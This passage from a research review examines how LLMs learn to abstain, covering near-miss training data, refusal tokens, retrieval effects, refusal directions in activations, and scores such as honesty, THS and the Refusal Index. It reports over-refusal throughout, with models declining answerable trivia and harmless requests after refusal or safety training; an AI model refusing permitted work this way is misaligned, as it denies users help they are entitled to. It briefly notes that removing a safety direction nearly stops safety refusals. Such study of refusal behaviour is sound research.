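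In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested this with time-related questions. They had Llama-3 70B write about 2,000 questions on news from after the fine-tuned model's training cutoff, each paired with a refusal, and about 2,000 similar questions on events dated before the cutoff. They added these to Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with almost no refusals, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the combined data.

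When the researchers added only the refusals, the model also began to refuse ordinary trivia. Its refusal rate on TriviaQA rose from about 0% to 15%, although the refused questions in training were all about time. As few as 200 refusals raised the rate. When the researchers paired each refusal with a near-miss example, a similar question that the model could answer, the rate on TriviaQA didn't rise. Alpaca already contained tens of thousands of ordinary answers, so the number of answered questions probably matters less than their similarity to the refused ones. A comparison with 2,000 additional random answered questions would have tested this directly.

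They also used CoCoNot, which Brahman and colleagues released in 2024. The dataset has about 10,000 refusals of requests that are incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported or unsafe, or that treat the model as a person, so it covers more than abstention in the narrow sense. It also has about 1,000 near-miss examples, which its creators call contrast data, and 379 more for testing. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3 8B refused after fine-tuning on a general chat dataset plus parts of CoCoNot.

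| Added training data | Incomplete requests | Indeterminate requests | Near-miss requests (should answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 38.7 | 1.3 |
| Refusals | 92.4 | 77.7 | 31.8 |
| Refusals and near-misses | 86.6 | 80.4 | 18.2 |
| Refusals and near-misses, with a refusal token | 90.7 | 85.8 | 13.3 |

Adding just one near-miss example to the training data for every ten refusals cut needless refusals from 31.8% to 18.2%. But refusals of incomplete requests also fell by 5.8 points, while refusals of indeterminate ones rose slightly. The model still refused far more near-miss requests than it did before it was trained on any refusals.

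The last row adds the paper's main idea, which is to begin every training response with one of two special tokens, one for refusing and one for responding. The model therefore has to choose between them before it writes anything else, and the probability of the refusal token measures how strongly it leans towards refusing. Adding the tokens improved all three figures. It also made the model more consistent. Over five attempts at each request, the model either always refused or always responded on 87% of requests, compared with 81% without the tokens.

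Developers can then change how readily the model refuses, without retraining it, by setting how high the token's probability must be to trigger a refusal. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The model points out that H. G. Wells wrote it when the threshold is low, but replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952 when the threshold is high.

A single threshold affects every kind of request. Setting it at 0.1 raised refusals of near-miss requests from 13.3% to 22.8%. Jain and colleagues therefore trained another version with a separate refusal token for each of CoCoNot's five categories, and lowered the threshold for just two of them. Refusals of indeterminate requests rose from 85.6% to 93.6%, and refusals of questions that treat the model as a person rose from 85.2% to 90.1%. Refusals of near-miss requests barely changed, from 11.6% to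 11.9%.

More recent recipes also contain near-misses, though they don't always call them that. *Abstain-R1* uses a version of SUM that pairs each unanswerable problem with its answerable original, and the K2 Team's review separates dated questions from similar undated ones. The full *Abstain-R1* model still refused 20.4% of answerable questions, so pairing doesn't remove over-refusal. However, the model trained on the first stage alone already refused 17.3%, and that stage used questions from many collections in which answerable and unanswerable items aren't always paired.

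## Does a learned boundary hold for other subjects, prompts and sources?

Refusal training might teach a model to estimate its own reliability. If so, its refusals should match what it can and can't answer in any setting. Or the training might only teach it to refuse in situations that resemble the training data.

Results on new subjects are mixed. Cheng and colleagues' models, trained only on trivia, still refused most of the Google queries they couldn't answer reliably. But R-Tuning made LLaMA-7B over-refuse far more in unseen domains than in familiar ones, and Guan and colleagues' supervised models refused nearly every Sudoku puzzle after training on Countdown. Researchers have also tested changes to the instructions in the prompt, the documents supplied with the question and the reason for declining.

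### Removing the instruction to abstain

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, on trivia, mathematics and long-form writing. A quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable. On short questions, a right answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering scored more on average than refusing when the chance of being right was above 10%. After one version of this training, Qwen3-4B refused 78% of the unanswerable problems in the SUM test, up from 5.5%.

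In a separate experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability to refuse depends on the instruction and hadn't become a general reasoning skill. Mixing in prompts without the instruction wasn't enough to make refusal a default. But this doesn't show that the model failed to recognise unanswerable questions, because a model may notice that information is missing and still answer if nothing in the prompt invites it to refuse.

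Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to refuse when the prompt includes the instruction and to answer when it doesn't. With the instruction, some of the sampled responses will be refusals, which training can reward. Without it, a model tuned to be helpful will rarely refuse, so training mostly rewards answers to solvable problems. Hindsight refusals could supply refusals for the half of the prompts that lack the instruction, but the researchers didn't try this.

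The original model's score on the same uninstructed prompts is missing, so it is unclear whether training reduced unprompted refusals or just failed to produce them. The researchers also don't report refusals of answerable questions, so the experiment doesn't show how the instruction affects over-refusal.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, which introduced SUM, also used an "I don't know" instruction in every training prompt, so its models' high refusal rates may depend on that instruction too. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers include such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

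### From short questions to harder and longer ones

In the main experiments, refusals extended to harder questions. Before training, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 34% of TriviaQA and 2.7% of SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. After training, it attempted 60% of TriviaQA and 6% of SimpleQA, and presumably refused the rest. Refusing more often where it knew less is the expected pattern if the model can tell what it knows, though a model could do much the same by refusing questions about obscure names. Training also reduced correct answers on SimpleQA to 0.7%.

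The trained Qwen3-4B also refused about 30% of requests for biographies, and MiMo-7B refused about 20%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution learned from short questions, but their long-form training may have rewarded refusals directly. A response earned 1 point if every claim in it had support, minus up to 0.2 for saying too little and another 0.2 for formatting errors. The judge was told that disclaimers needed no support, so a plain refusal could apparently earn 0.8. The biographies are therefore weak evidence that refusal spreads from short questions to long ones.

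### Adding retrieved documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the most relevant passages in the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This changes what the model can answer, because a passage may supply a fact the model never learned or distract it from one it did learn.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how retrieved passages affect refusals. The researchers first sorted factual questions into known and unknown by sampling the model's answers without documents. They then asked the questions again, either with ten unhelpful passages or with one helpful passage among nine unhelpful ones. A search system had ranked the unhelpful passages as similar to the question, but they didn't contain the answer. The researchers call these passages irrelevant, though they can also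 mislead. The researchers didn't separately test passages that state a false answer.

When given ten unhelpful passages, the original Qwen2.5-7B refused 36% of the questions it could answer, compared with none when given no passages. When one of the ten passages was helpful, it again refused none.

These refusals were almost unrelated to what the model knew. The reported refusal rates and precision imply that it also refused 37% of the unknown questions, almost the same share. The passages also made its answers less accurate. Of the questions it answered, it got 41% right without documents and 17% right with the ten unhelpful passages. Many of its refusals may therefore have prevented wrong answers, even on questions it could have answered without the documents. Those were still over-refusals for the system as a whole, because it could have ignored the search results.

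### Can training with documents help?

Zhou and colleagues compared R-Tuning without documents with in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents in the training prompts. In one version of in-context fine-tuning, every passage was unhelpful, and the target was the right answer for known questions and "I don't know" for unknown ones. In another, every passage was helpful, and the target was always the right answer. A mixed version combined the examples from the unhelpful-only version with prompts that contained both helpful and unhelpful passages, and the target for those prompts was always an answer.

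The table gives the percentage of known and unknown questions that each model refused. "Known" always means known without documents. The rates for unknown questions are calculated from the study's other figures.

| Training | No documents: known / unknown | Ten unhelpful: known / unknown | One helpful, nine unhelpful: known / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 5 | 36 / 37 | 0 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 11 / 28 | 68 / 76 | 7 / 7 |
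| In-context, unhelpful only | 4 / 17 | 27 / 58 | 17 / 29 |
| In-context, helpful only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| In-context, mixed | 0 / 3 | 2 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

R-Tuning made over-refusal much worse when the documents were unhelpful. The model refused 68% of the questions it could answer, and it was only slightly more likely to refuse the ones it couldn't. Without documents, as in its training, its refusals were much more concentrated on the questions it couldn't answer.

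Training with unhelpful passages worked best when the test passages were also unhelpful. In that setting, the trained model got 33% of all the questions right, compared with 11% for the original model, and refused unknown questions about twice as often as known ones. But it had also learned to disregard documents. When one passage contained the answer, it got 64% right, compared with 86% for the original model, and refused 23% of the questions, all of them needlessly.

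The other two versions of in-context fine-tuning nearly eliminated over-refusal, but mainly because the models almost stopped refusing. When given ten unhelpful passages, the model trained only on helpful ones got 40% right and 60% wrong. Zhou and colleagues present the decline in over-refusal as an advantage of training with helpful passages, but that training also increased under-refusal.

They also tried using a separate system to control refusals, based on how uncertain the model's answers are with and without documents. If the model is confident without documents, the system can use the model's own knowledge. It considers refusing only when neither the model nor the documents seem to provide an answer. With ten unhelpful passages, the original model's over-refusal rate was 77% with a simple uncertainty threshold and 28% with this method. For the model trained with unhelpful passages,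 the rates were 46% and 18%. Both methods used thresholds tuned on separate questions. The test included only unhelpful passages, so it doesn't show how well the method works when search results vary in quality.

### Do different reasons for declining look alike inside a model?

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern associated with refusing by averaging the activations for questions the model should decline, averaging them for similar questions it should answer, and subtracting:

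direction = average activation (should decline) − average activation (should answer).

The result is a direction in activation space. Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs, which should make the model refuse more, or subtracts it, which should make the model refuse less.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed such directions for three reasons to decline: ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. They used 64 pairs of questions for each. In one ambiguity pair, both questions ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out, but only one includes the year that identifies which film is meant. A missing-knowledge pair asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. A harm pair asks how to pick a lock and how to plan meals.

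In Qwen3-4B, adding a direction in the middle layers increased refusals of questions the model should decline, except for harmful requests, which it already refused every time. Adding the direction also increased refusals of questions the model should answer, for all three reasons. Adding random directions had no clear effect.

Steering with the missing-knowledge or harm direction affected all three kinds of refusal, but steering with the ambiguity direction left refusals of harmful requests unchanged. For example, when asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a real film, the model originally said that it didn't recall her. With the harm direction subtracted, it named an invented actress. A developer who uses steering to reduce one kind of refusal could therefore also reduce another.

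Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning perpendicular. For the most effective directions, it was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These values are low, but higher than those for random directions in the same model, which were typically within about 0.02 of 0.

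Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap between the knowledge and safety directions, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. A classifier trained on the models' activations to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that models first select refusal and then, in later layers, the reason for it.

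The prompts may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Son and colleagues kept a set of prompts only if all six models refused both requests that called for refusal and answered both matched controls, so their directions probably reflect whether a model is about to refuse as well as why. Their knowledge prompts also involve sensitive subjects such as private data, fraud and weapons. A model asked for an invented person's phone number might refuse on privacy grounds, regardless of whether the person exists.

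*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison across 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. The similarity between directions in Gemma-2-9B was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Some of this similarity may come from the method, which subtracts the same average for harmless prompts from most of the categories.

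Steering with any of the 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, indeterminate, beyond their capabilities or treated them as people. Different kinds of refusal therefore seem to share only part of their mechanism. The shared part controls how readily the model refuses, so strengthening it doesn't help the model choose which questions to refuse.

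A direction may also capture the wording of a refusal instead of the reason for it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and concludes that a classifier that distinguished refusals from wrong answers was detecting this opening before the model wrote it.

None of these studies tests whether a model can recognize which real facts it doesn't reliably know, because their missing-knowledge questions are about invented people and works.

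### Does training for one reason spread to others?

Safety training can also make models decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 16,000 such requests, and older models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of those in the test set. Most of the requests are in a training set, paired with responses that distinguish safe readings from unsafe ones, and the researchers report that fine-tuning on it reduces needless refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* measured the effect of stock refusal sentences. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of one set of harmless requests after training on refusal sentences followed by explanations, but 71% after training on the explanations alone. The researchers then restored the refusal sentence only for harmful training prompts containing "shoot". Compliance with harmless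 questions containing that word fell from 88% to 72%, but didn't change for "drug" or "steal" and fell by only 2 points for "kill". Compliance also fell from 60% to 42% for "money", so the effect wasn't confined to "shoot", but it still seems mostly tied to particular words.

Son and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that changes in refusal spread between knowledge and safety questions. They fine-tuned three models on hindsight refusals selected by CRaFT, on FalseReject, or on both in sequence. The table gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions, and of harmless XSTest requests that look dangerous, that the models then refused.

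| Training | Llama-3-8B: trivia | Llama-3-8B: harmless | Qwen2.5-7B: trivia | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless | Gemma-2-9B: trivia | Gemma-2-9B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 26.4 | 24.5 | 35.3 | 12.2 | 82.8 |
| Knowledge refusals | 39.7 | 59.6 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 37.5 | 68.6 |
| FalseReject | 32.3 | 12.4 | 40.0 | 20.4 | 41.9 | 79.6 |
| Knowledge refusals, then FalseReject | 30.5 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 18.2 | 23.7 | 32.4 |
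| FalseReject, then knowledge refusals | 49.5 | 74.8 | 43.6 | 65.8 | 44.9 | 84.2 |

Training on knowledge refusals more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless requests and also raised Qwen's, though these requests had nothing to do with gaps in knowledge. Gemma's refusals of them fell, but the original Gemma, oddly, had refused a larger share of the harmless requests (82.8%) than of the unsafe ones in the same test set (78%).

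FalseReject, which reduced needless safety refusals in all three models, also increased refusals of trivia questions. In Llama, trivia refusals rose by 15.1 percentage points, while right answers fell by 14.6 and wrong answers by only 0.6. So nearly all the net increase in refusals corresponded to a fall in right answers. Some of this may be damage to the model's abilities, because Llama's accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 65.5% to 50.3%.

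The order of training mattered too. Llama refused 15.2% of harmless requests when FalseReject came last and 74.8% when knowledge refusals came last. Son and colleagues suggest that putting safety training first makes the model broadly reluctant to respond. But training on knowledge refusals alone also made Llama and Qwen refuse more harmless requests, so the final stage may have overridden what the model learned earlier. The study doesn't report repeated training runs, which would show how stable these differences are.

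### Self-knowledge or habit?

The model that Zhou and colleagues trained with unhelpful passages remained selective when tested without them, refusing 17% of unknown questions and 4% of known ones. If it had learned only a habit of refusing, it would have refused both equally often.

The model's refusal rate didn't carry over, falling from 42% overall with the passages to 10% without them. R-Tuning had the opposite problem, with refusals rising from 19% to 72% when unhelpful passages were added. A model that estimated its own reliability well might refuse more often when given confusing documents, but it shouldn't refuse the same questions much less often when the documents are removed.

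These models probably have some general information about what they know, but the point at which they refuse depends heavily on the setting. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the instruction stopped refusals of unanswerable questions altogether. A refusal rate measured with one prompt is weak evidence of how the same model will behave with another, so developers who add search or change the system prompt need to measure both over-refusal and under-refusal again.

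## Which scores tell a better boundary from mere caution?

Suppose model A refuses 75% of the questions it can't answer correctly and 10% of those it can, while model B refuses 95% and 40%. On a hard test where A can answer 20% of the questions correctly, it refuses 62% of all questions. B also refuses 62% on an easier test where it can answer 60% correctly. A's refusals include two over-refusals per hundred questions and B's include 24, a difference that the overall refusal rate doesn't show.

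A change in the refusal rate is just as hard to interpret. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* that prompting a model to be more cautious can raise the rate without improving its choice of questions to refuse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives an example from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Adding a line to the prompt made them abstain more often, but their abstention didn't follow the confidence threshold stated in the prompt.

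Even the number of abstentions depends on how abstention is defined. For one model in that study, a grader classed 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that detected explicit declarations classed only 1% that way.

### Two refusal rates

The simplest improvement is to report two rates:

- u, the share of unknown questions that the model refuses
- o, the share of known questions that the model refuses, which is its over-refusal rate

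With a perfect boundary, u is 100% and o is zero. A model that refuses at random has equal u and o, however cautious it is.

Itai and colleagues report a similar pair, the abstention rate and the over-abstention rate, and *Abstain-R1* also gives separate refusal rates. But both sort questions by whether they call for abstention or have an answer, so the refusal rate on questions that have answers can overstate over-refusal.

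If model A has a lower over-refusal rate but model B refuses more of the questions it should, the two rates alone don't determine which model is better, so researchers usually combine them into one score.

### Scores that change with the mix of questions

Cheng and colleagues' truthful rate is the share of all questions that the model either answers correctly or correctly refuses. Suppose a model always gets known questions right when it answers them and always gets unknown ones wrong. If K is the share of known questions, then

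truthful rate = K(1 − o) + (1 − K)u.

The table shows this score and several others for models A and B, each multiplied by 100. The formulas for the last three are below.

| | 60% known: A | 60% known: B | 20% known: A | 20% known: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 36 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Refusals | 36 | 62 | 62 | 84 |
| Accuracy when answering | 84 | 95 | 47 | 75 |
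| Truthful rate | 84 | 74 | 78 | 88 |
| Reliability, with half a point per refusal | 72 | 67 | 49 | 54 |
| Honesty score | 82.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 77.5 |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 39 | 33 | 13 | 11 |

A has the higher truthful rate when 60% of the questions are known, B has the higher rate when 20% are, and the two tie at 40%. The ranking depends on the mix of questions in the test because A does better on known questions and B does better on unknown ones.

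Accuracy when answering favors B on both tests because it ignores the right answers lost to refusals.

Guan and colleagues' reliability score gives one point for a right answer and half a point for a refusal. If c, w and r are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, the score is

c + r/2 = (1 + c − w)/2.

It therefore ranks models by right answers minus wrong answers. In this example, it produces the same rankings as the truthful rate.

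Hongshen Xu and colleagues proposed a different reliability score in 2024. It is a weighted average of the share of right answers and the share of responses that aren't wrong, with weights that depend on how often the model answers. The formula simplifies to

c + r(1 − r).

A refusal is thus worth half a point on average only when the model refuses half of the questions. An and Xu show that on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions, a model that refuses every one scores zero, while a model that refuses half and gives false answers to the rest scores 0.25. Once a model refuses more than half of the questions, replacing a refusal with a wrong answer can raise its score.

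An and Xu's alternative is the harmonic mean of the F1 score for answering and the F1 score for abstaining, so it is low if either one is low. This fixes the problem with unanswerable questions, but the ranking still depends on the share of known questions. A leads B by 83 to 74 when 60% of the questions are known, but trails by 72 to 78 when 20% are known.

The mix of questions does matter when choosing a model for a particular use. If users mostly ask questions that neither model can answer, B may be the better choice. But a developer checking whether a training method improved the boundary needs a score that doesn't change when someone adds harder questions to the test.

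### Prudence, over-conservativeness and honesty

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, compare a model's responses before and after refusal training. They define two scores:

- **Prudence** is the share of refusals among questions that the original model failed or refused and that the trained model still doesn't answer correctly.
- **Over-conservativeness** is the share of refusals among questions that the original model answered correctly.

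Their honesty score combines the two:

honesty = ½ (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

In the example of models A and B, prudence equals u and over-conservativeness equals o. The honesty score is then the truthful rate on a test with equal numbers of known and unknown questions. It doesn't change with the real mix of questions, but it always gives both kinds equal weight. A model that answers everything and a model that refuses everything both score 50.

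Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B-Chat on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, after sampling ten answers to each. They compared four kinds of training data:

- **Absolute** gives a refusal to a question only if all ten answers were wrong.
- **Confidence-Num** uses the same rule but adds a numerical confidence, such as "about 90%", to the answers.
- **Confidence-Verb** expresses the confidence in words instead.
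- **Multisample** keeps all ten responses and replaces each wrong one with a refusal, so a question with three right answers appears three times with an answer and seven times with a refusal.

The table gives their results on TriviaQA, along with a version of the original model that they only prompted to admit ignorance.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
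| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence-Num | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

All four kinds of training did better than prompting on the honesty score. Over-refusal was also much lower than the 43% in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The labels probably explain part of the gap, because Absolute keeps an answer if one attempt in ten succeeds, while Cheng and colleagues required all ten. The model here was also larger, and a question counted as "known" if the original model got it right once.

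Accuracy in this table includes responses that contain both a refusal phrase and the right answer, so it can overstate how often the model answered without refusing.

Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model shouldn't be able to answer, and had the model generate 1,000 questions that it probably could answer. Confidence-Verb refused 80% of the first set and 4% of the second. Absolute refused fewer of the first set (34%) and more of the second (8%). Two AI judges found that Confidence-Verb and Multisample, the only methods tested for this, caused almost no loss of helpfulness on ordinary requests such as summaries and creative writing.

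Later work has reused the names of these scores but defined them differently, so the two versions aren't comparable. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) calculates prudence, over-conservativeness and honesty from fixed labels that specify which questions any model should refuse, such as requests for live prices or private information. Its over-conservativeness score counts every refusal of an answerable control question, whether or not the model knows the answer.

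### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues, who developed CRaFT, argue that the older scores can rank a worse model above a better one. They imagine a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and two trained versions of it, M₁ and M₂. The table gives the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

| Original result | M₁: right / wrong / refused | M₂: right / wrong / refused |
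|---|---|---|
| 50 questions right | 30 / 10 / 10 | 25 / 10 / 15 |
| 50 questions wrong | 0 / 10 / 40 | 5 / 5 / 40 |
| Total | 30 / 20 / 50 | 30 / 15 / 55 |

M₂ gives as many right answers as M₁ and fewer wrong ones, so it is better overall. Yet its honesty score is slightly lower, at 0.794 compared with 0.800. M₂ has learned to answer five questions that the original model failed, but this raises its honesty score only a little, and the score falls by more because M₂ refuses five extra questions that the original got right.

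Zhu and colleagues also report truthful rates of 0.80 for M₁ and 0.75 for M₂. These figures appear to count every answer to an initially known question as right, including ten that were wrong, and every answer to an initially unknown question as wrong. If we add right answers and correct refusals, as Cheng and colleagues do, both models score 0.70. The truthful rate then no longer ranks M₁ higher, but it still doesn't show that M₂ is better.

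A model that refuses exactly the 50 questions it originally got wrong gets a perfect honesty score, and so does a model that has learned to answer all 100 correctly. This is fair for a score meant only to measure the boundary, but it makes the score unsuitable for choosing the more useful model.

Zhu and colleagues' own measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), uses a graph with the share of right answers on one axis and the share of wrong answers on the other. The original model is at the point E₁ = (c₁, w₁), the trained model is at E₂ = (c₂, w₂), and a model with only right answers is at A = (1, 0). With O as the origin, the score is a ratio of cross products, which measure areas:

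THS = (OE₂ × OE₁) / (OA × OE₁).

The top of this fraction is c₂w₁ − w₂c₁ and the bottom is w₁. Dividing gives a much simpler formula:

THS = c₂ − w₂(c₁/w₁).

THS is the share of right answers minus a penalty for wrong ones. The penalty is the share of wrong answers times the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. On MMLU, the original Llama-3-8B got 66.8% right and 33.1% wrong, a ratio of 2.02. After CRaFT it got 53.3% right and 9.6% wrong, so its score is 53.3 − 9.6 × 2.02, or 33.9. Zhu and colleagues report 34.0, and rounding explains the difference.

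If the original model refuses a random half of the questions, its right and wrong answers both halve and its THS is zero. A model that refuses everything also scores zero. A positive score therefore means that a model did better than random refusal would, but not necessarily that it has a better boundary. For example, ordinary fine-tuning without any refusals gave Llama-3-8B a THS of 8.0 on MMLU because the model got more questions right.

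However, the penalty also fixes how much confidence the model should have before it answers. A penalty of λ for each wrong answer implies a break-even confidence of λ/(1 + λ). Here λ is c₁/w₁, so the break-even confidence is

c₁ / (c₁ + w₁),

which is simply the original model's accuracy when it answers. It therefore differs from one test to another:

| Original model and test | Right / wrong | Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence |
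|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 80.6 / 19.5 | 4.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

In Zhu and colleagues' score, a wrong answer by Llama-3-8B on a science exam carries ten times the penalty of a wrong answer by Llama-2-7B to a Google query. The harm done by the errors doesn't justify this difference. The researchers wanted a score without adjustable settings, but the original model's accuracy acts as a hidden one.

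This explains why CRaFT could lose many correct answers and still score higher than plain hindsight labelling. On ARC-Challenge, the extra refusals it caused in Llama-3-8B were worthwhile only if the break-even confidence was above 0.60, and under THS that confidence is 0.81.

In the simplified setting of models A and B, where the original model answers everything and gets exactly the known questions right, c₁/w₁ is K/(1 − K). Substituting the two refusal rates gives

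THS = K(u − o).

The honesty score in the same setting is ½(1 + u − o). Both scores rank models by the gap between the two refusal rates, so both place A above B regardless of the mix. THS keeps the ranking stable by changing the penalty for a wrong answer to offset the change in the mix. But the value of THS still depends on K, which is why A's score falls from 39 to 13 on the harder test. So it is misleading to compare THS values between tests, or between models that started with different accuracies.

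### Is model B worse or just more cautious?

Model A can have a higher honesty score or THS than model B without having a better boundary. B could score lower because it is too cautious, which a different prompt or threshold might fix. To compare the models fairly, we need to know how they would perform if they were equally cautious.

A developer can test for this by varying the model's caution, either by asking for more or less confidence in the prompt or by changing the threshold for a refusal token, and measuring the error rate among the answers at each setting. Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered gives a risk–coverage curve. If one model has a lower error rate than another at every share answered, it is better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on that test. If the two models are at different points on the same curve, they differ only in caution.

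On the test with 60% known questions, A answers 64% with an error rate of 16%, and B answers 38% with an error rate of 5%. These two points don't show whether the models share a curve, but a standard model from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can give an estimate. Suppose a model has some level of doubt about each question and refuses when the doubt is high enough. If doubts about known and unknown questions follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres is

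separation = z(u) − z(o),

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A separation of zero means that the model can't tell known questions from unknown ones. Greater caution changes both refusal rates without changing the separation.

Using unrounded values, A's separation (0.67 + 1.28) is 1.96 and B's (1.64 + 0.25) is 1.90. If A became cautious enough to refuse 40% of known questions, it would refuse about 96% of unknown ones, compared with B's 95%. So the two models distinguish known from unknown questions almost equally well, and differ mainly in that B is more cautious.

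The same calculation changes how Yang and colleagues' results look. The table uses prudence and over-conservativeness as estimates of u and o. Non-AmbigQA, which wasn't part of the training, is a set of clear Google queries with unambiguous answers.

| Method | TriviaQA: honesty | TriviaQA: separation | Non-AmbigQA: honesty | Non-AmbigQA: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 60.6 | 0.73 | 57.4 | 0.79 |
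| Absolute | 68.9 | 1.23 | 60.6 | 0.80 |
| Confidence-Num | 74.4 | 1.44 | 67.5 | 1.10 |
| Confidence-Verb | 74.1 | 1.47 | 68.7 | 1.13 |
| Multisample | 75.9 | 1.46 | 70.2 | 1.07 |

Multisample has the highest honesty score on both tests, but its separation is about the same as the two confidence methods'. Its lead seems to come from greater caution. On Non-AmbigQA, it refused 24% of the questions the original model had got right, compared with 14% for Confidence-Verb. Absolute's advantage over prompting on that test also disappears when measured by separation. The confidence methods improved separation on both tests, so their higher honesty scores aren't the result of caution alone.

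These estimates depend on the assumption of two equal bell curves, and small differences between the estimates mean little. A full curve for each model would be better evidence.

### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues developed a related measure, the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse harder questions than easier ones, and 0 if difficulty makes no difference. It doesn't require dividing questions sharply into known and unknown.

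Estimating both probabilities directly would require many attempts at each question. The researchers instead use two passes:

1. They ask each question once and let the model refuse.
2. They ask the refused questions again under a prompt that requires an answer.
3. They sort the questions into four groups, according to whether the model refused at first and whether its answer was right.
4. They assume that the tendency to refuse and the tendency to err follow a joint normal pattern, and find the correlation ρ that best fits the four counts.
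5. They convert ρ into a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

As printed, the definition counts refusals as errors, which would automatically create a correlation. The two-pass procedure avoids this by using the answers from the second pass. It gives values between 0.8 and 0.87 for models A and B on both of the tests above, so their boundaries also look similar by this measure.

Pan and colleagues checked whether the Refusal Index responds to caution by testing five models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of refusing. The index varied by an average of 9% around its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy when answering and 22% for SimpleQA's F-score. The index was less stable for Gemma-3-12B, varying by 23%, so changing the prompt may sometimes change more than a model's caution.

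Across models, the index also correlated strongly (0.85) with a more compute-intensive measurement based on 100 attempts per question.

The Refusal Index has a smaller advantage for ranking models. Agreement between its rankings across eight test settings was 0.47, compared with 0.90 for the F-score, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random rankings would score about 0.25. Pan and colleagues argue that the F-score is stable mainly because it measures accuracy. After they statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate, agreement fell to 0.39 for the F-score but was 0.49 for the Refusal Index.

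Because the index uses only rankings, it can't detect a boundary in the wrong place. A model that refuses every question with a pass rate below 0.95 has a sharp boundary and ranks the questions well, but it would be too cautious to be useful for most purposes. Evaluators also need a second measure that shows where the model starts refusing.

### Known before training or known now?

All these scores depend on knowing which questions a model could have answered. Most researchers label the questions using the original model's answers, so the labels are easy to collect and identical for every trained version. But training changes what a model knows, so a trained model can lose answers labeled as known or gain ones labeled as unknown.

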